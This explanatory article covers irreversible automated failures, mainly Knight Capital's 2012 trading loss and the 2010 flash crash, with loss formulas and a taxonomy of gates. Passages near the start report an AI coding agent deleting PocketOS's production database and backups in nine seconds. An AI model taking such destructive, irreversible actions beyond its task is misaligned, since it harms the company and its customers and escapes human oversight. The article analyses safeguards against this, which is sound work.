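# Automated systems that caused irreversible losses before people could intervene

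## What makes an action irreversible, and how the time to intervene is measured

Companies let software trade shares, send payments and manage stored records without a person approving each step. When such software goes wrong, it can do lasting damage before anyone intervenes. Whether a faster reaction would help depends on how the damage builds up.

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, bought and sold unwanted shares for about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's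 founder, Jer Crane.

Disconnecting the program at Knight after ten minutes would have prevented most of the unwanted trades. Reacting quickly at PocketOS could not have prevented any of the deletion, because it was over before anyone knew about it.

### Orders, databases, API calls and coding agents

A trading order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated number of shares, often with a price limit. Once it is matched with another trader's order, the trade goes through and binds both sides. Large brokers use a program called a router to send orders. It takes a customer's order, called the parent order, and sends one or more child orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares are available there.

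A database is an organised store of records such as reservations and payments. Engineers call the live system and its data "production", and they usually keep a separate "staging" copy for testing changes. Programs pass instructions to one another through an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of requests that a service accepts. Each request, or API call, carries a token, a string of characters that works like a key. If the token is valid, the service carries out the request.

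Railway is the hosting company that stored PocketOS's data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained on Railway's behalf that its API had never required confirmation, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. The API had no "are you sure?" prompt because a script cannot answer one.

A coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text, including computer code) with tools that let it run commands, edit files and call services to complete a software task. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and plans again, and the user regains control only when the agent finishes or fails. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an agent typically fills gaps in its information without telling anyone, so nobody has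 a chance to object. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, an agent's wrong command may have changed a record or sent a payment by the time anyone notices.

### Irreversible for whom

An action is irreversible if the people responsible cannot undo its effects with the means and authority they have. Older definitions tend to leave out the important qualification about means and authority.

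In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) distinguished ordinary database changes from what he called "real" actions. A database can reverse an ordinary change because it keeps a log of the old values, but it cannot undo a real action, such as a cash dispenser paying out money. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, Gray gave drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile as other examples.

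Whether an action can be reversed can also depend on other parties, not just on the action itself as in these physical examples. Gray gives the example of a travel agent whose customer cancels a trip after the agent has booked flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a finished deal with another company, so the agent cannot simply erase it. The agent has to make a second deal that offsets the first, such as a cancellation, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. Share trades are similar because each has a counterparty, who may be happy with the deal as it stands.

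PocketOS is an even clearer case of a deletion that the customer could not undo but the host could. Crane could not get his data back because the deletion had also removed the backups, and his most recent recoverable copy was three months old. He wrote that more than 30 hours later, Railway could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab then reported that Railway, which keeps disaster backups at a separate site, had recovered the database. The time to intervene also depended on how the deletion was requested, since Railway's web dashboard allowed 48 hours to cancel the same deletion and the API allowed none.

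This complicates schemes that label the action itself. Zhai and colleagues classify agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them. They call an action irreversible when no compensation exists or when its cost is prohibitive, as with deleting unique data without a backup. Such labels are useful in planning because a designer can assign them before the agent starts work. But a cost that is prohibitive for a small company may be trivial for its host. And on the day of the deletion, Crane had good reason to think that no recent backup existed. The label should also record who would undo the action and what access they have.

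### How long a stop takes, and what it saves

The time to intervene runs from the first harmful action until a stop takes effect. It has four parts:

T = noticing + diagnosing + deciding + stopping

Noticing ends with the outcome signal, the first information about the action's result that reaches a person or program able to stop it. A customer's complaint counts only once it reaches someone with access to the controls. Diagnosing means finding out what is happening and which system is responsible. Someone must then decide to stop that system, which can be slow when stopping it also halts legitimate business. The stop itself also takes time to work.

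Nuclear safety analysts use much the same breakdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating how often reactor staff will fail at a task, which divides their response into detecting a cue, understanding it, deciding and carrying out the action. The method also covers coordination between teams, which matters whenever the people who notice a fault are not the people who can stop it. It compares the time staff need with the time available. In one analysis of a pressurised-water reactor for the NRC, the time available ended at the latest moment when an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, and it was longer than the operator needed.

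Staff can fail by getting the task wrong or by running out of time. The NRC's method combines the two probabilities, P_c for the first and P_t for the second, like this:

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

If no time is available, P_t and P both equal 1, however good the staff are. Training and practice lower P_c, but in this case that doesn't change P.

What a stop saves depends on where the point of no return lies. This is the moment after which stopping the system no longer restores what has been lost. In a run of bad trades every trade has its own point of no return, so a stop spares the firm the later trades and does nothing about the earlier ones. The total loss is the loss rate summed over the time to intervene:

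L = ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

Here r(t) is the loss per minute at time t after the first harmful action. If the rate is constant, the formula reduces to L = r × T.

Suppose a broker's faulty program loses $200,000 a minute. Staff need 4 minutes to notice, 15 to find the fault, 3 to decide and 2 to disconnect the program, so the broker loses $4.8 million in 24 minutes. A kill switch, which lets staff disconnect a system without first finding the fault, would remove the 15 minutes of diagnosis and reduce the loss to $1.8 million.

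The general formula is a sum because the loss rate can change. Suppose the broker has no kill switch and, ten minutes in, someone tries a repair that doubles the rate. The broker loses $2 million in the first ten minutes and $5.6 million in the remaining 14, for a total of $7.6 million instead of the $4.8 million it would have lost without the repair. An automatic limit that rejected all further orders once losses reached $500,000 would have taken effect after two and a half minutes, before anyone had noticed a problem.

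When one command does all the damage, the sum collapses into a step. Write D for the whole damage and t* for the point of no return:

L = 0 if T < t*, and L = D if T ≥ t*

A hypothetical hotel-booking firm would have to spend $1.5 million to reconstruct its records. If a mistaken command wipes them and the deletion becomes final after two seconds, the firm loses $1.5 million whether its staff need 20 minutes to react or have trained hard enough to react in one.

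The firm could instead make deletions final only after 48 hours. The 20-minute reaction would then be more than fast enough, and it would not matter much if nobody looked until the next morning. This delay changes t* without requiring the staff to react faster, but the firm has to set it up before the command arrives.

Accidents can combine the two patterns. A company whose bookings are deleted loses the data at once, then loses business for every hour it works without them. Stopping the agent does not end the second loss, which continues until someone restores the data or rebuilds it by hand. Crane spent the following day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

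### Warnings that arrive early and go unread

Sometimes the information arrives before the harm begins. On the morning of the Knight accident, an internal system began sending automated e-mails about the underlying fault at about 8:01, and it sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. With that much notice, the invented broker above, which took 24 minutes to react, would have had more than an hour left before the opening.

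Nobody at Knight acted on the messages. The SEC found that the firm had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. An e-mail that nobody opens is not an outcome signal, because it has not reached anyone who could act. The SEC concluded that a procedure for feeding these messages into the firm's monitoring could have prevented the accident. Somebody would still have had to work out what the error description, "Power Peg disabled", meant before the opening bell.

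The running sum and the step both describe this kind of failure poorly, because people had time to intervene and did not use it. A kill switch would not have helped before 9:30, since nobody knew of a reason to press it. A firm can assign a particular person to read such messages. It can also set the program not to start trading while an error remains unexplained, which works even if nobody reads the messages.

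### Five kinds of gate

A program that refuses to start until someone clears an error is an example of a gate, which is any check that an action must pass before it takes effect. Gates fall into five kinds:

- A hard block rejects the action, and the person making the request cannot override it.
- A soft warning shows an alert that the user can dismiss.
- Human approval holds the action until a person has agreed to it.
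- A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much money, a system can put through in a given period.
- A delay lets people cancel the action for a set time before it becomes final, as with a soft delete, which hides data but keeps them recoverable.

A gate that suits one pattern of loss may be useless against another. Rate limits reduce r(t), so they help when losses accumulate. Crane lists the lack of a rate limit among the faults of Railway's API, but a single call did the damage at PocketOS, and almost any rate limit would have allowed it. His demand for a confirmation step that the agent cannot complete by itself is stronger. That condition matters because a coding agent can type "DELETE" into a box as easily as a person can.

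People cannot approve every file that an agent opens, so only some actions can require human approval. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an organisation should decide which ones by policy, tool by tool, rather than rely on the model to classify an action as high-impact from the wording of a request.

Database designers have long used delay. Gray's rule was that a system must hold back any real action until the transaction it belongs to commits, meaning that all its other steps have succeeded. This protects against a transaction that fails halfway, but not against one that runs perfectly and should never have started. A fixed waiting period covers that case because people can see the result while they can still reverse it. Trading is too fast for a 48-hour wait, so a broker needs a check that a program can make instantly, such as a hard block on orders that would take the firm past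 a set limit.

An action must also have to pass through a gate for the gate to stop it. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool was not a gate, because it displayed positions after the trades had happened and could not stop the next order. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which did not have the delay. The company has since applied the same delay to API deletions.

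## Knight Capital: losses that grew while staff searched for the fault

The SEC found that Knight had checks against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled orders in-house. But customer orders went through these checks before reaching the router, and on 1 August 2012 the fault was in the router. The 212 customer orders that set off the accident were ordinary and passed every check. The router then turned them into millions of faulty orders, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market.

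The main public account is the SEC's settlement order of 16 October 2013. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

### How one server came to run old code

Knight accounted for about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares, and its router, SMARS, alone accounted for 1 percent or more. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was due to start its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme to attract small investors by offering them better prices. The SEC had approved the scheme only on 3 July. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part from the first day.

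The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers, where an order could still activate it. When Power Peg was in use, a counter tracked how many shares of each parent order had been traded, and the router stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the program so that another application could use it. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, so it did not discover that the function no longer stopped when an order was complete.

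An order could carry a flag, a yes-or-no setting that determined which function the router used. For the new program, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new program on servers with the new code but started Power Peg on servers with the old code, so reusing it was safe only if every server had the new code.

SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review.

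Suppose a customer wants to buy 100 shares. A working router might buy 60 on one exchange and 40 on another, and then stop. The eighth server would buy the same 60 and 40 and then keep buying, because it had no working count of what it had bought. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

An early Bloomberg News report, *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*, cited two unnamed people who said the old software had multiplied trades by one thousand. But the SEC's account contains no fixed multiplier. The server kept sending orders, and the SEC's totals work out at nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order.

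### How the positions became a loss

In about 45 minutes, the 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, meaning it owned shares it did not want. In the other 74 stocks, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them.

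Knight's orders were large enough to move prices. In 37 of the stocks, they made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight therefore probably bought many shares at prices its own orders had pushed up, and sold others at prices they had pushed down.

The loss became final later, when Knight sold what it had bought and bought back what it had sold short. *Preventing Crashes*, by Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman, puts the loss at $10 million a minute. That figure gives a fair idea of the scale, but it spreads a loss Knight realised afterwards over the 45 minutes of trading.

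Knight's trades became final before the size of its loss did. Each trade bound Knight as soon as it went through, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. The size of the loss was not final while Knight still held the shares. In principle, Knight could have waited for better prices, but it was short of capital. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to take the accumulated shares at a discount.

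The first estimate of the loss was $440 million, more than Knight Capital's second-quarter revenue of $289 million (The New York Times, *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, 2012). The company later reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million, including related costs, or about 7 cents for every dollar of unwanted position.

On 6 August a group of investors put $400 million into Knight in return for stock that would convert into most of the company. The money kept Knight in business but did not undo the loss, much of which fell on existing shareholders. Knight's shares had closed at $10.33 the day before the accident and were at $2.84 when Bloomberg News reported on its cause.

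### From the first e-mail to the last order

The 97 unread e-mails concerned a separate group of orders, which customers had marked for trading before the market opened. The e-mails mentioned both SMARS and Power Peg, so they could have helped staff find the right program after the opening, but staff did not use them then either.

People noticed soon after trading began that something was wrong. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up at the opening in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer's order. The exchange's chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, said that it had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a press report, based on unnamed sources, that put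 the call at about 9:35.

Staff spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the fault. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, its growth did not show which program was responsible. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions without the limits that applied to them, so the person watching had to know that the 33 Account's limit was $2 million. PMON also sent no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and produced inaccurate reports. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg News that staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

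During the search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Going back to the last version that worked is a common response when trouble follows an update, and John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, defends the decision on those grounds in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). But the old version contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". Orders that the seven servers would have handled properly now activated the same fault as on the eighth. To make the removal safe, Knight would also have had to stop orders carrying the flag, which required a diagnosis it did not yet have.

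The SEC does not give the time of this attempted repair, but trading volumes may indicate it. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared NYSE volume in all stocks that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12 percent above average in the first minute and 116 percent above it in the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the average, and was close to normal by 10:15. A peak almost half an hour after the opening would fit a repair that spread the fault to more servers. It could also reflect other traders reacting to the price swings.

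Accounts differ on how the trading ended. The SEC writes that Knight stopped sending the orders, but according to the report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange called several times before it decided to shut the firm off. Both accounts could be true if Knight and the exchange acted at about the same time. In either case, Knight stayed connected to the market while its technology staff looked for the fault.

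### Which checks would have stopped it

A second technician could have prevented the accident by checking the installation before 1 August. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server. Allspaw doubts that reviews offer much assurance, and he cites Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher who chaired a review of the Space Shuttle's software in 1992. NASA was spending $100 million a year on maintaining that code, and the review still found gaps. But the Shuttle's reviewers had to judge whether complicated code was correct, while a reviewer at Knight needed only to confirm that eight servers held the same code, which a short script can do. The reviewer would still have needed the right instructions, because someone told to make sure that the new program worked might have tried it on one of the seven correctly updated servers and approved the installation.

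The e-mails gave Knight 89 minutes before the opening, about twice as long as it later took to stop the router. The SEC does not report the facts needed to judge whether treating them as alerts would have been enough. Allspaw asks whether the same system had sent such messages before, and whether the people who received them trusted them. If similar e-mails arrived on ordinary mornings, staff might have ignored the alerts as well. Blocking SMARS until someone had cleared the error would have avoided this problem, but it would have led to some false alarms.

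After the opening, the most precise gate would have been a comparison of the orders entering the router with those leaving it. The SEC noted that Knight had no such control. Write Q for the number of shares in the parent order, F for the shares already traded, and O for the shares in child orders still waiting at an exchange. The router may send a new child order of c shares only if

F + O + c ≤ Q

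For the 100-share order above, F reaches 100 after the purchases of 60 and 40, and the check then rejects every further child order. The check would have stopped each of the 212 orders at the first surplus share, whatever caused the fault.

In practice, F and O are hard to keep up to date. A commenter signing as JC wrote on Allspaw's post that exchanges sometimes reject cancellations, messages take an unpredictable time to arrive, and connections drop and then replay old orders. A broker might therefore allow some margin above Q. Even a generous margin would have done little harm at Knight, where the parent orders were small retail orders and each led to an average of almost 1.9 million shares traded.

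Power Peg's old counter once did much the same job as this check, until Knight accidentally disabled it while rearranging the program. This is a good reason to put the check in a separate program between the router and the exchange. JC similarly argues for independent "risk gateways" that limit the damage when a router fails.

Knight had one control on the prices at which SMARS could trade. A buy order's limit price could be no more than 9.5 percent above the best offer, and a sell order's no more than 9.5 percent below the best bid. The control did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were bound for the opening auction, as all 212 were. Even if it had applied, it would not have restricted the number of orders at prices close to the market.

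### How soon a capital limit would have acted

A limit on the firm's total position works without comparing individual orders. Knight had already assigned the 33 Account a limit of $2 million on its gross position, which is the value of long and short positions added together. But it had not connected this limit to any control that could reject orders. A rough calculation shows what the connection would have been worth:

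$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

$2 million ÷ $2.5 million per second ≈ 0.8 seconds

An automatic limit would therefore have stopped the orders about one second after the trading began. This calculation assumes the position grew at a constant rate for 45 minutes, but the volume figures suggest it grew more slowly at first. If the rate in the first minute was one-twentieth of the average, the account would have reached $2 million after about 16 seconds, still well before the exchange telephoned.

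Knight might not have been able to run its business with such a tight limit. The 33 Account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not have told from a breach which system to stop, and a block would have had to cover all of them. The SEC does not report how often the account passed $2 million on a normal day. A limit for the whole firm would probably have been much higher. The results below for higher limits assume the same constant rate and the same loss of 7 cents on the dollar.

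| Limit on gross position | Time to reach it | Loss on unwinding |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.14 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $70 million |

The estimated losses for the lower limits are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less. Even a limit of $1 billion, 500 times the limit Knight had set for the account, would have prevented more than four-fifths of the loss.

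To work, such a limit must also count unfilled orders the firm has already sent. Otherwise the firm can be within its limit while orders at the exchanges are about to push it over. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these left out outstanding orders. However, one trading group did have certain strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

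### A rule for when to disconnect

The SEC also concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had no such guidance, and its staff tried to stop the trading by finding the fault. If Knight had told them to disconnect the router when positions were building up and nobody could explain them within five minutes, the firm would have accumulated about $740 million in positions and lost about $51 million, assuming a constant rate. That is a ninth of the actual loss, but far more than an automatic limit would have allowed.

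Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues would have expected Knight to stop the trading much sooner. David Lauer, who had worked at a high-speed trading firm until the year before, said he would have been surprised if it had taken even a minute or two. Another expert, Howard Tai, said that every firm he had worked for had an automatic kill switch in case all else failed.

Allspaw (2019) later discussed Knight in connection with "sacrifice decisions", in which people give up something they value to avoid a greater loss, and contrasted it with the NYSE trading halt of 2015. If a technician disconnects one of the country's largest brokers by mistake, the firm loses a morning's business. If the firm has written down beforehand when to disconnect, the technician does not have to weigh that loss alone while the positions grow.

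### Whether these checks are only obvious in hindsight

Allspaw's main objection applies to this whole analysis. He argues that the SEC's order compares Knight's conduct with a rule and was never meant to explain the accident. He says that listing what people could have done differently does not explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and makes the decisive moments look more obvious than they were. In his view, words such as "appropriate" and "reasonably designed" mean little if a regulator applies them only after an accident, because Knight's controls would then have counted as appropriate on 31 July, the day before the accident.

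The objection is fair for some of the SEC's suggestions. The SEC wrote that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. That is true, but a broker has a great deal of old code, and only the accident made this piece stand out. The e-mails present the same problem. The objection doesn't apply to a capital limit, because the firm can set one without predicting which program will fail.

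JC added that the SEC had required pre-trade limits well before the accident. Allspaw replied that the rule was imprecise, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about the right limit. He is right that the amount is debatable, but any of the limits in the table would have prevented most of Knight's loss, even though they differ by a factor of 500.

### What Rule 15c3-5 already required

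The requirement JC had in mind is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues, including those that trade with their own money. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains that a broker's controls must systematically limit the financial exposure this access creates.

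Two of the rule's provisions are directly relevant to the accident. One requires controls that prevent orders from exceeding pre-set credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole. Under the text reproduced in Nasdaq's *SEC Rule 15c3-5*, these controls work "by rejecting orders", so the threshold is a hard block. The other provision requires controls against erroneous orders, including those that exceed set sizes or prices and those that appear to be duplicates. A router that keeps buying after it has filled the customer's order is, in a sense, producing duplicates.

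The rule also requires that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. PMON, though flawed, was a control of this kind, but Knight had nothing that enforced a firm-wide threshold before a trade.

Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011. The SEC gave brokers until 30 November 2011 to put the capital thresholds in place, according to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, a client note from the law firm Cadwalader. The threshold requirement had therefore been in force for eight months when the accident happened.

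### Why Knight's reviews missed the gap

Knight's compliance department had assessed the firm's controls before the first deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, which would not reveal a missing control. PMON could pass this test because it displayed positions, as it was supposed to. The staff did not consider that PMON could not stop an order, or what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

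Later reviews had the same weakness. Knight adopted written procedures for the reviews in August 2011, but staff disagreed about whether some of these required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that controls existed. One procedure was supposed to test whether the controls were reasonable, but it did not require reviewers to look at the two that would have mattered most on 1 August: controls for rejecting duplicate orders and orders that exceeded a firm-wide capital threshold.

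The reviewers also lacked a full description of the firm's systems. A September 2011 draft left out a trading group that produced a significant share of Knight's orders, and staff were still adding important systems to it in July 2012. They spent considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. He certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the rule required him to certify that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that he believed Knight complied. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates, also believing that it complied.

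Knight had also had a smaller accident that might have prompted a wider review. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems. On Monday morning, one of its market-making desks, which continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, was still generating quotes from the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

The firm responded by restricting that system to market hours and making it stop quoting after any trade, an automatic stop of the kind SMARS lacked. It also added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These repairs were sensible, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders with nothing to stop them. The SEC criticised it for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

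Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, whose review would cover firm-wide capital thresholds and their automatic connection to order entry. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the SEC had not yet issued formal guidance on the rule, so other brokers had to learn from the settlement how broadly the SEC interpreted it.

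In answers to common questions published in April 2014, the SEC's staff left the size of each threshold to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", Mondaq reports. Some firms have continued to set unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks or to rely on outside vendors' controls without understanding how they work, according to *Market Access Rule*, a summary of examination findings by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.

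## Flash crashes: automated traders reacting to one another, and the pauses that stop them

A capital limit would have stopped Knight because one firm was building up positions it did not want. Prices can also collapse when every firm is within its limits and every program is working as its owner intended. In a flash crash, prices fall steeply and recover much of the loss within minutes, often with no news to explain the move. A flash crash hit European shares in 2022 after Citigroup placed a mistaken order.

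The best-documented flash crash happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. Bad financial news from Europe had already unsettled investors. According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, was down 1.8 percent at 2:00 p.m. New York time, 4.4 percent at 2:40, and 8.6 percent a few minutes later. It recovered quickly and closed down about 3 percent.

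The recovery did not help people who had sold at the bottom. As at Knight, each trade became final separately, except for the most extreme ones, which the exchanges later cancelled.

### A sell program that followed trading volume

The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published it in September 2010. The report starts with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500. Someone who sells E-Minis gains when the index falls, so an investor with a large share portfolio can sell them as insurance. Each contract was worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day.

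At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, for this purpose. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, with no minimum price or minimum duration.

As a precaution, a volume target makes the program sell less when the market is quiet. It also makes the program sell more when trading is heavy, on the assumption that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But on 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold a position for long. These firms bought some of the contracts, bringing their combined holding to about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, according to FOW's *Big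 E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. With few other buyers available, they then traded largely with one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

All of this counted as volume, so the program sold faster. A simple model shows the effect. Let B be the number of contracts that others trade per minute for their own reasons, and k the number of times fast firms pass on each contract the program sells. Total volume V then settles at

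V = B + 0.09V(1 + k), so V = B ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + k))

Suppose B is 20,000. If nobody passes the contracts on (k = 0), V is about 22,000 and the program sells about 2,000 a minute. If fast firms pass each contract on five times (k = 5), V rises to about 43,500 and the program sells about 3,900 a minute, even though no more investors want to keep the contracts. Once k exceeds about ten, V has no stable value, and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

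The real program finished in about 20 minutes, selling an average of 3,750 contracts a minute. The same fund manager had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time.

By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 E-Minis, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The price had dropped more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

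### Five seconds without trading

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-Mini trades, automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause came from a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. Many investors leave stop orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. The CME's rule pauses trading when a chain of these orders would carry the price beyond a set range.

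Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, gave the E-Mini's price as about 1142 at 2:00 p.m., 1056 at its lowest and about 1113 at 3:00. The price had regained two-thirds of its fall within 15 minutes of trading resuming.

The CME's rule responded to the price and applied to every trader at once, so the CME, unlike the staff at Knight, did not have to find a faulty program first. Buyers only needed to see that the E-Mini was cheap and to have time to place orders before the next wave of selling, even if they could not explain the fall. The fund manager's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the recovery cannot have depended on finding and stopping it.

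One episode is weak evidence that the pause caused the recovery. A rule that pauses trading during the steepest part of a fall will often do so near the bottom, when buyers might have arrived anyway. But the price began to recover within seconds of the pause, after falling almost continuously for several minutes, and SEC and CFTC staff found that buying interest grew while trading was stopped.

### Why individual shares kept falling

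The pause covered the E-Mini but not the shares in the index. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop trading after a large price move, so staff could check whether the prices were real and how much risk the firm was carrying. Each stop made sense for the firm that used it, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares just as the futures were recovering.

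Many of the firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings began sending those orders to the exchanges instead, which increased the selling there. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving quickly, but the same shares kept trading on other exchanges.

When the ordinary buy orders ran out, sell orders reached "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or sell at up to $100,000 that firms posted only because exchange rules required them to quote some price at all times. Nobody expected to trade at them. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices more than 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

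### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, replied to the staff report the day after it came out. It called the fund manager's orders legitimate and pointed out that they made up only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume. More than half of them went through while the market was rising, and in the steepest three and a half minutes they accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. The company also argued that a volume target adapts to liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price.

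CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but the figures are consistent with the staff report, according to which the program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the low. The comparison with total volume is weaker, because fast firms had inflated that volume by trading with one another, so net selling is a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions sold about 80,000 more contracts than they bought, while investors who were adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000 contracts, which exceeded this gap of 30,000, the buyers could have absorbed everything the other sellers wanted to sell, although some may have bought only because the price was low.

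High-frequency firms were the other main suspects. *The Flash Crash*, an academic study, concludes that they did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the days before. The 16 high-frequency accounts it identifies made almost a third of the day's trades but together rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts. Firms that hold so little can act as buyers for a few seconds, but they cannot absorb 75,000 contracts. During the 23-minute recovery, some long-term investors sold more than 110,000 contracts net, more than during the fall, but prices still rose because other long-term investors bought as many. The lack of long-term buyers during the fall seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount of selling.

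Another suspect emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. He had used a program to place large sell orders in the E-Mini and cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, made it look as though many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have helped discourage buyers, but investigators never established whether he caused the crash or only made conditions worse, according to News Anyway's *When Algorithms Collide* (2026).

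### A price limit or a wider pause

The fund manager could have given its program a price limit. The E-Mini stood at about 1142 at 2:00 p.m., and the SEC's percentages imply a price of about 1111 at 2:40. A rule to stop selling once the price fell 3 percent below its 2:00 level would have taken effect at 1108, shortly after 2:40, and a 2 percent rule would have taken effect before 2:40.

The 3 percent rule might have come too late, and it would have restrained only one seller. According to CME Group's figures, the program made few of the sales in the final minutes, when fast firms and other investors were already driving the price down. The rule would have removed more of the earlier selling that started the process. But it would also have left the fund manager without its insurance on a day when prices were falling, which is one reason a firm might choose a loose limit or none.

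A pause across linked markets does not depend on any one trader's caution. The US had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The Dow was down about 9 percent at its low. CME Group asked regulators to require the same price limits in shares and share futures, along with brief pauses like its own. The proposal would have imposed requirements on CME's competitors, but the events in individual shares support it. A five-second pause might have been too short for thousands of shares, some with no real buy orders left. A minute or more would have given firms time to check their data and resume trading.

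### Today's price bands and market-wide breakers

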